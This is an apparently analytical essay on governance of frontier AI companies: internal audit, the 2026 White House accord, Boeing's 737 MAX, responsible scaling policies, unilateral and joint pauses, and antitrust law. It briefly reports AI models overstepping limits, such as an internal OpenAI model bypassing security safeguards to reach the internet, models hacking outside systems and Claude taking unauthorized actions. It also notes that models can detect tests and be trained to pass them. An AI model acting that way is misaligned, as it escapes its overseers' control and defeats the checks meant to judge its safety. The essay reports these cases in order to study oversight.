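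An outside auditor could do some of this, but would know less about the company, see less of its confidential work, and usually visit only occasionally. Schuett therefore recommends having both. He concedes that the internal unit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the skill of its staff.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses what to audit and how often. Auditing a model directly reveals the most about its dangerous abilities, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its results become outdated as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing governance, such as who can approve a release or override a safety objection, costs less and stays valid for longer. According to 2024 figures the paper cites, a major model came out roughly every 110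 days, so an annual audit could come after two or three models had already been released.

Access is harder to settle, because the technical records that make an audit convincing are also the ones rivals would most like to see. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access their task requires. That seems sensible in a close race, though it lets a company employee decide what the outsiders see.

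Few developers had made firm commitments of this kind by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. Seven got 0% for involving internal audit, and the best, Microsoft, got 50%. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored above 25% for having a board risk committee explicitly responsible for AI safety. Commitments to outside audits were more common; G42 scored 90% and Anthropic 75%. The scores rate only published policies, so they would be too low for a company with good unpublished practices and too high for one that ignores its own policy.

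### Would more lines mean more safety?

There is little evidence that the three lines reduce risk, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether they do. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors around the world, 75% of those who knew the framework said their organisation used it, but that shows only that it is popular. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. A survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited business units, and managers of the audited ones perceived a larger fall in risk. However, perceived risk may differ from actual risk, and none of these companies was building frontier AI.

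Critics of the framework argue that the second line tends to be too close to the staff who generate revenue and gradually adopts their attitudes. It may also lack the expertise to challenge them, or fail to notice that it sees only what they choose to show. Others complain that sharing responsibility for a risk among several people leaves nobody really responsible for it.

Extra checks can give false comfort if they aren't independent. Suppose each of three checks has an even chance of missing a serious fault. If they work independently, the fault gets past all three only one time in eight. But if the second and third checks rely only on the first one's test results, they miss whatever it missed, and the fault gets through half the time, as it would with a single check. To avoid this, an auditor should rerun at least some tests from scratch and choose which ones without consulting the developers.

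### What happened at Google, Meta and OpenAI

Google reorganised its AI units in response to competition. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within weeks the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged Google Brain and DeepMind into a single unit under Demis Hassabis, and wrote that this would "significantly accelerate" progress. The new unit, Google DeepMind, announced its first Gemini model that December. In 2024 it also took over Google's responsible AI teams and the team behind the Gemini app, so DeepMind, which had once sought independence from Google, was now building one of the company's main products.

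The merger probably sped Google up, because two teams that had been competing for computing power could now share it. It is unclear by how much, because Google would have hurried to respond to ChatGPT under any structure. The effect on safety is harder to judge. Google DeepMind has a safety framework, but in March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing the model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. The *Financial Times* also reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some research papers for six months so that rivals could not use them. The delay may slow other companies a little, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the work.

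Google's internal review was under strain even before the merger. In April 2023, Bloomberg and the *New York Times* reported that reviewers had warned against releasing Bard, Google's first answer to ChatGPT, and that the director of their group had overruled them and softened their assessment. The director replied that she had corrected mistakes in the assessment and added further risks to it. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, so even on her account they had no power to hold the release.

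Meta reorganised its AI units because it was behind its competitors. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. That June, Mark Zuckerberg gathered the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, after Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Wang's company, Scale AI. In August Wang divided the unit into four groups, for frontier models, long-term research, products and infrastructure. None of the four worked mainly on safety or audit, although Meta had safety staff elsewhere. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the unit but spared the frontier group. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

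Fewer conversations probably make a company faster, but some of those lost may be objections. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta also planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews for changes to products such as Instagram. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, which would move work from the second line to the first. Meta said people would still review new and complex issues. More than a year later, the reorganisation has not yet brought Meta level with the three leading American companies.

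In July 2023, OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team. The promise was meant to protect safety research, and no rival had forced OpenAI to make it. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that week, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". According to *Fortune*'s sources, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Competition probably helps to explain why OpenAI did not keep its promise.

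The promise was also easy to break. OpenAI planned to spread the promised 20% over four years, and *Fortune* reported that nobody had settled how much was due each year, so executives could say that the team's share would come later. If a company's capacity doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a fixed amount worth 20% of today's capacity will be worth 5% of capacity a year from now. Under a stronger promise, the team would have received a percentage of capacity each quarter, its leader could have used it without asking, and internal audit would have reported the actual figure to the board. Directors would then have learned of a shortfall within about three months.

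OpenAI's later record suggests that staff still had trouble getting executives to heed their warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises a *New York Times* report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. An audit unit might not have understood the danger any better, but it would have given the staff who did someone to tell besides the executives who wanted to hurry.

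### The White House accord

That report appeared on 29 September 2026, the day President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

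1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

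This is close to the three lines of defence with an outside auditor added. The board committee is the most useful part, because it would let the internal team bypass the chief executive. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* calls the internal team "empowered", which could mean many things. The team would be much stronger if the committee also hired its head, set its budget and had to approve any dismissal.

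The accord creates no new legal requirements and no penalties. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

The government has since set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one working group deals with the accord and that a defence official is building a system for companies to report incidents early. The task force warned that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate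 fixes, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date. As of 6 December, none of these deadlines had passed.

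The schedule also has gaps. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against. In the December statement, the internal team's job is to monitor model safety, whereas in the accord it is to check whether the monitoring works. A company could meet the December wording by relabelling its existing safety team and still have nobody checking that team.

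### What more safety effort would achieve

The accord leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes, so in Gan's race model it does not slow the race at all. It could still lower the risk if the new controls led companies to put more into safety. Gan estimates the possible gain by raising every company's safety share of computing power:

| Safety share | Share the companies then put into capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
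|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% |

Diminishing returns are one limit on the gain. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no reserved computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Five times the computing power therefore makes learning only 0.5 + 0.5 × √5, or about 1.6, times as fast. If the companies kept to their old speed, the risk under Gan's equations would be about 46%. But because they are racing, all three move their remaining computing power into capability research, which shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 16 and raises the risk to 53.6%.

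In the last row, companies stop serving customers altogether. Real companies could not do that, so they would probably speed up less and keep more of the safety gain. But the accord does not require a 25% share, or any share. Gan also notes that the model does not measure how well audits work. Audits might help mainly by making sure that the existing 5% goes to real safety work, which the model assumes already happens.

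### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a company's own checkers can fail under competitive pressure, even when a regulator oversees them. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead, which would take less time and require less retraining of pilots.

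The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In the final design, a single faulty sensor could set it off. This happened on two MAX flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees. Delegation was decades old and was not a response to Airbus, and US aviation had become very safe under this practice. The FAA had previously appointed the engineers who acted for it and dealt with them directly, although Boeing paid them. But under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose these representatives itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. There were about 1,500 of them, supervised by an FAA office with only a few dozen staff.

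The US House Transportation Committee published the findings of its investigation in September 2020. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and training. One of the employees representing the FAA also agreed.

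Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of up to $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator sessions. When Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, several FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

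Boeing's managers could have acted on those survey results two years before the first crash. The hurry did not even save time, since US authorities grounded the MAX for 20 months. An AI company might not face such a clear penalty, because most of the harm from its model could fall on people who have no way to stop its use.

In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who could act as a representative and made it illegal for Boeing's supervisors to interfere with them. Boeing also changed who the representatives reported to, which helped. But an expert panel concluded in February 2024 that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and through the rankings that decide who is laid off in a downturn.

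Boeing's representatives worked to detailed federal standards built up over decades, while AI companies largely write their own. If the representatives gave in to pressure despite those standards, a safety team at a frontier developer is probably easier to pressure.

### Signs that a check has lost its independence

An internal check stops a dangerous release only if the checkers find the problem, report it, and get someone to act. Suppose they find 80% of serious problems, report half of those, and managers act on half of the reports. The check then stops 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, of dangerous releases. Better tests that find 95% of problems would raise that only to about 24%. Getting staff to report 90% of what they find, with the original tests, would raise it to 36%. A company can therefore have excellent tests and a nearly useless check, and a director or regulator should look for trouble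 at each step:

- **The builders decide what the checkers see.** Auditors who have to request each document, or who never rerun a test themselves, will mostly confirm what the builders already believe.
- **The checkers' resources depend on the people they check.** OpenAI's leaders could turn down the Superalignment team's requests for chips while the company was building products with the same chips.
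- **The launching executive influences their pay, promotion or dismissal.** This can persist after a reform, as it did at Boeing, so an evaluator should read the pay and promotion rules as well as the organisation chart.
- **Findings get milder on the way up.** Comparing the checkers' first draft with the version that reached the board would show this, and would have helped to settle the dispute over Bard.
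- **The launch date comes first and the testing has to fit.** Employees told the *Washington Post* in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the testing of GPT-4o into about a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners.
- **Staff stop raising concerns, or raise them only after leaving.** An anonymous survey can pick this up early if the results go straight to the board.

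None of these signs is conclusive alone. A chief executive may have good reasons to overrule a safety team, which can be wrong and has its own incentive to exaggerate. A company could require the executive to send written reasons to the board committee before the release, along with the team's original objection. Directors could then compare both with what the model did over the next few months and see whose judgement was better.

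## Slowing down without waiting for rivals

When a safety team finds a serious problem, executives may agree it is serious but still not want to wait for a fix, because rivals will keep working in the meantime. Waiting anyway is unilateral restraint, which means slowing down or taking more care without assurance that rivals will do the same. A company can decide to do this case by case, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, or commit in advance to slow down under stated conditions.

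### How a conditional safety policy works

In an advance commitment of this kind, a company specifies a threshold, which is a dangerous capability that a model might reach. It also specifies the safeguards it must have in place by then and what it will do if they aren't ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), reward people who find ways around them, and protect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from theft. Under the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if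 its safeguards fell behind, according to a passage quoted by PC Gamer.

The length of the delay depends on when the model would reach the threshold and when the safeguards will be ready. If the model would reach it in June, the company waits three months for safeguards that will be ready in September, but doesn't wait at all if they are ready in May. A racing company therefore has a reason to move people onto safeguards, which a pause of fixed length would not give it. A company that always finishes its safeguards on time could become safer without becoming much slower.

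The weak point is that the company usually judges for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Anthropic has since redefined that threshold twice. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Doubling means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one, so if an ordinary year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the second test excludes cases where AI dramatically speeds up research but overall progress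 stays steady because other sources of progress are slowing down. It reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That is defensible, but the exclusion lets a company depend heavily on automated research before the second test applies.

Anthropic changed its policy again in May 2025, eight days before it first activated its stronger safeguards, so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. It argued that people were more likely to misuse the model by getting around the classifiers than by stealing the weights, which may well be right. But when a change comes just before the rule applies, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was made because it was sensible or because it was convenient. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it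 takes effect. A 90-day wait before any loosening took effect would make the policy harder to weaken under pressure.

### What the policies allow if a rival goes ahead

Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their positions on whether a careful company should keep its promise to wait if a rival releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone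 at Anthropic who takes significant responsibility for the 2026 rewrite, concedes that despite these exceptions readers could easily think the company had committed to pausing even if rivals did not, and that Anthropic was to blame for that impression.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit" to following on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not yet happened.

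Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival. The first would probably not apply today because the leading American companies are nearly level, and one careless company close to the frontier would rule out the second.

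In the December 2023 draft of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would not deploy a model that still posed a high risk after safeguards, or keep developing one that still posed a critical risk. The draft made no exception for rivals' conduct. The Decoder reported that under the April 2025 version, models with "High" capability need safeguards before deployment, models with "Critical" capability need them during development, and OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

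That version also says OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

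| Policy | If safeguards aren't ready | If a rival goes ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training of more powerful models | Loosen only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy the model | May lower the requirements, while acknowledging the risk and pressing for regulation |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Delay at the highest threshold if well ahead, or if all close rivals are safe | No promise to wait |
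| OpenAI, December 2023 | Do not deploy at high risk, or keep developing at critical risk | No exception |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Hold back deployment, or at the critical level development | May lower the requirements if it meets four conditions |

OpenAI can't loosen its requirements without evidence about a rival, while Anthropic's promise to delay takes effect only once it has evidence about its rivals. So when nobody knows what the others are doing, OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper. Anthropic's rule may be a more honest description of what a company would do under pressure, and since April 2026 Anthropic has explicitly stated that it remains free to pause even when its policy doesn't require it.

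The argument for loosening safeguards is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model may add little risk. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, each badly controlled model adds to the danger, so a rival's carelessness doesn't justify more of it. A better clause would let a company relax only the safeguards against misuse that a rival's model has made pointless.

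Such clauses could also let one company's poorly safeguarded release weaken safeguards at others. Suppose two companies' safeguards rate 8 on some scale, and a third company releases a model whose safeguards rate 4. If the first two adopted OpenAI's clause, both could lower theirs to 5 and still have stronger safeguards than the third, provided they judged that this added little risk.

### The delays of 2026

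On 1 September, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had paused part of its training, although it had earlier said that following its own safety rules would make a pause unnecessary. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models the same month. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal OpenAI model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

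Anthropic's decisions in November were different because no incident forced them, at least by Amodei's account. He announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

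Some news reports conflated this with a separate pause on releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. That pause has no end date. The company had also held back full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing it and strengthened its monitoring.

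The fourth measure is a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research that would make later models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

These measures affect different stages of AI development. A release pause doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. A pretraining delay holds up one large step while other research continues. Only the 14-day wait directly interrupts the use of each model to help build the next.

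Commenters under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pretraining delay was real. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and moved its computing power to the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the company used the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead. Anthropic could help settle the question by letting METR, SecureBio or Accenture, all of which it has given "employee-like access", compare its training schedule from before the decision with how it used its chips between November and January.

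The staffing changes may matter more than the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Their work could reduce the danger even if the next model were released on time.

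Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but this is only weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and investors may also have expected the delay to have little commercial effect.

### Two or three days, or 27%?

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates this effect. The effect is small because research and development continue during the six weeks, and the company can use that time to find improvements that help once pretraining starts.

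The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff period, since it would apply to successive models. Lifland's median estimates, which come from an uncertain model, are that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The difference shows why a short, repeated wait can slow progress more than a longer one-time delay.

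Gan considers a far more drastic restraint, in which one of three racing companies cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to a lower share and keeps it there throughout the takeoff period, whatever its rivals do. The table compares the result with a common rule that sets the same share for all three. Without any restraint, the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Careful company's research share | Each rival's research share | Chance of catastrophe if one company acts alone | Chance under a common rule | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved alone |
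|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The first row uses the coordinated level, the share that would be best for the three companies' joint value. Most of the drop in risk comes from the careful company no longer adding much danger of its own. Gan's equations imply that the risk would have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had stayed at 50%. The rivals also slow down, which lowers the risk by another four percentage points.

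The rivals slow down because, with the careful company practically out of the contest, each one's chance of the prize rises from a third to almost a half. Each rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, and a month's head start is worth a smaller share of what it stands to lose, about 2.25% instead of 2.5%. On Gan's formulas, this lowers a rival's racing hurdle from 8.3% to about 7.5% a month. The response depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, if the prize is worth less than three times what each survivor gets anyway, a small step back by one makes the others speed up.

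The careful company would finish its takeoff period after 69 months, about four years behind its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%. No company is likely to accept that voluntarily.

Lifland's figure measures the time gained from one modest delay, while Gan's measures the risk removed by almost giving up the race. By a crude conversion, Anthropic's six weeks achieved much less than 27% of what a law could. In Gan's model, a delay of two or three days by one racing company would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. But that calculation leaves out the extra people working on safety and the better security for the weights.

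### Whether one company should act alone

The main objection is that the lead may pass to a less careful rival, and this risk also depends on the length of the delay. In Gan's contest, arriving six weeks later than two level rivals would cut a company's chance of winning the prize by about two percentage points. Arriving two or three days later would cut it by just over a tenth of a point. Such a short delay would do little to slow the pace of development, but it would also barely affect who wins.

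The objection is much stronger against a long pause. A company that stopped for a year could lose customers, revenue and researchers, and with them its influence over how others build AI. Whether that makes the world less safe depends on who takes its place. If the nearest rival is about as careful, the main difference is who profits. Amodei still rejects stopping altogether. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

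A company with a comfortable lead can wait for a while without falling behind. The commenter RogerDearnaley suspects that Anthropic now worries less about Chinese companies catching up, partly because it and OpenAI have made distillation harder. Even if that is true, OpenAI and Google are much closer and could overtake Anthropic if it waited.

Slowing down alone could also influence other companies, and Amodei hopes it will do so through recruitment and example. On the same day as his essay, OpenAI's leaders published one proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. That shows some common ground, but Amodei's announcement can't have persuaded them in a few hours, and making a proposal is much easier than accepting a delay. It would be stronger evidence of influence if rivals adopted a 14-day wait of their own over the next few months.

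Going too fast can also make it harder for a company to recruit. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they think it has brought the industry closer to AI that improves itself. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public. If a company attracts talent by its reputation for care, slowing down may help it keep the people it needs to compete, which would offset part of the disadvantage.

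Trying a measure before a government requires it has practical value. During a 14-day wait, Anthropic has to decide which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. It will also find out how easily its staff can get around the rule. Lifland values the trial partly for this reason. If Anthropic published the problems it ran into, legislators could write a better rule, and other companies would find it harder to argue that such a rule was unworkable.

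David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump made his AI adviser, has replied to companies calling for a slowdown that they are already free to slow down. He is right about a company acting alone. No law required Anthropic to start its next training run in November, and the company didn't start it then. But that freedom doesn't reduce what a company loses by waiting. As the gap between Gan's two hurdles shows, a company can sincerely want a common rule and still not want to slow down first.

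Sacks's reply is stronger against a company that asks for rules while neglecting measures it could easily take. A company can move staff to safety work, secure its model weights, admit outside evaluators and wait two weeks before using a new model for research, all without agreement from rivals. When a company asks for a common rule, a legislator could reasonably ask which of these it has already done, and what it would do next if its rivals did the same.

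## Agreeing with rivals to slow down

A company that won't slow down first may still be willing to slow down together with its rivals. If they all slow down, none loses ground to the others, which achieves much of what a common rule would without legislation. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic made a conditional offer of this kind in mid-2026, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

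Public appeals for a pause have achieved little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked every AI company to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead explains that none could be confident the others would follow. An agreement could give them that confidence, but American competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less.

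### What the companies would have to settle

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed scheme in 2023. As Felstead (2025) summarises it in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, it has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
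3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

A company that admits a failed test loses much less if its rivals pause too. In Gan's race model, a company that waited three months while two rivals level with it kept going would lose about 8% of its stake, mostly because its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 29%. If all three waited, each would lose less than 1%. These figures leave out the benefit of lower risk, which would make waiting more attractive in both cases.

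A drawback of the notice to rivals is that they would learn a company has reached a new capability. Withholding the company's name would help only a little when there are three likely candidates.

The companies also have to agree on what counts as failing. A pass mark set in advance leaves less room for argument than a judgement made under pressure, but it covers only the dangers someone thought to test for. Companies could also train their models to pass, and recent models can often detect when they are being tested. A fixed wait after every new frontier model, like Anthropic's 14-day one, would avoid most of these problems, but it would also delay models that turn out to be harmless.

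The agreement also has to define "similar models." If the companies define similarity by the amount of computing power used in training, one of them could reach the same capability with a smaller, more efficient model. To slow the pace, the agreement has to limit the failed model's use inside the company, not just its training and release. But safety researchers will often need to run the model to find out what is wrong with it, so the companies have to agree on who may use it and for what.

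How the pause ends affects how hard the companies work on the problem. If each may resume as soon as its own model passes, they will compete to find a fix, and some may settle for a poor one. If they all have to resume together, they have no reason to rush but also little reason to finish early. Letting each company resume separately is probably better if an outside evaluator decides whether the fix is good enough. The agreement should also have an expiry date, so that a long pause continues only if the companies choose to renew it.

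### Checking that everyone has stopped

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as the main way to verify a pause. These are outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access who check that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

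Evaluators would first need a complete account of a company's chips, including those it rents. Suppose it has a million chips, and its records show 600,000 serving customers and 250,000 doing permitted safety research. The evaluators would have to find out what the other 150,000 are doing. They would also have to check some of the recorded uses, since the company could record a training run as serving customers.

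Chip records would reveal a large training run, but they could easily miss a small experiment that discovers a better training method. Evaluators would have to read research plans and talk to staff to catch that. Employees should also be able to report violations to the evaluators without going through a manager, because a frontier company would find it hard to hide a large project from everyone who disapproved of it.

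For most purposes, the evaluators need only tell rivals whether a company has kept to the limit. Sharing more, such as test scores or training schedules, could speed up the race and would also create legal problems.

A penalty large enough to deter cheating would be hard to agree on and to enforce. In Gan's example, a company that secretly worked through a three-month pause would raise its chance of the prize from 33% to 38.5%. Before counting the added danger, that gain is worth almost 8% of the company's stake, meaning everything it stood to gain or lose. If evaluators had an even chance of catching the company, and it could keep its lead when caught, the penalty would have to exceed 15% of the stake, or $150 billion for a stake of $1 trillion. Hardly any company would sign such a contract, and American courts usually refuse to enforce penalties far above a reasonable estimate of the loss.

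Faster detection would deter cheating more than a larger fine. If the evaluators reliably caught a cheating company within two weeks and the other companies then went back to work, the cheater would gain little more than 1%. The threat to resume is also credible, since the others would want to resume anyway. But one company's cheating would end the pause for everyone.

### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

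American competition law, usually called antitrust law, rests mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

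Courts usually decide whether an agreement is unreasonable by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, which means they don't consider any justification. Agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output normally fall into this group, because they so rarely help customers.

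A joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output, such as an agreement among oil companies to pump less, which raises the price. If AI companies agree to hold back better models, customers have to use older ones, and each company faces less pressure to improve its products or cut its prices. Customers would be affected in the same way even if the companies were acting purely out of fear for public safety.

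Felstead notes that courts may decline to apply the *per se* rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with, or in an industry where competitors must cooperate for the product to exist. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules. It still struck the limits down. AI companies would find it hard to argue that they must cooperate, since each can build a model alone, but the argument about courts' lack of experience may fit an emergency pause fairly well.

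The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also prosecute the companies and their executives. A friendly administration couldn't remove the legal risk, because state attorneys general and customers can sue even if the federal agencies choose not to. Customers who win receive treble damages, or three times their loss.

### Is safety a defence?

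The most awkward precedent for a pause is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price for a job. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless engineering and endanger the public. People now make much the same argument about the AI race. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act," because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public and a court could not decide otherwise for one profession.

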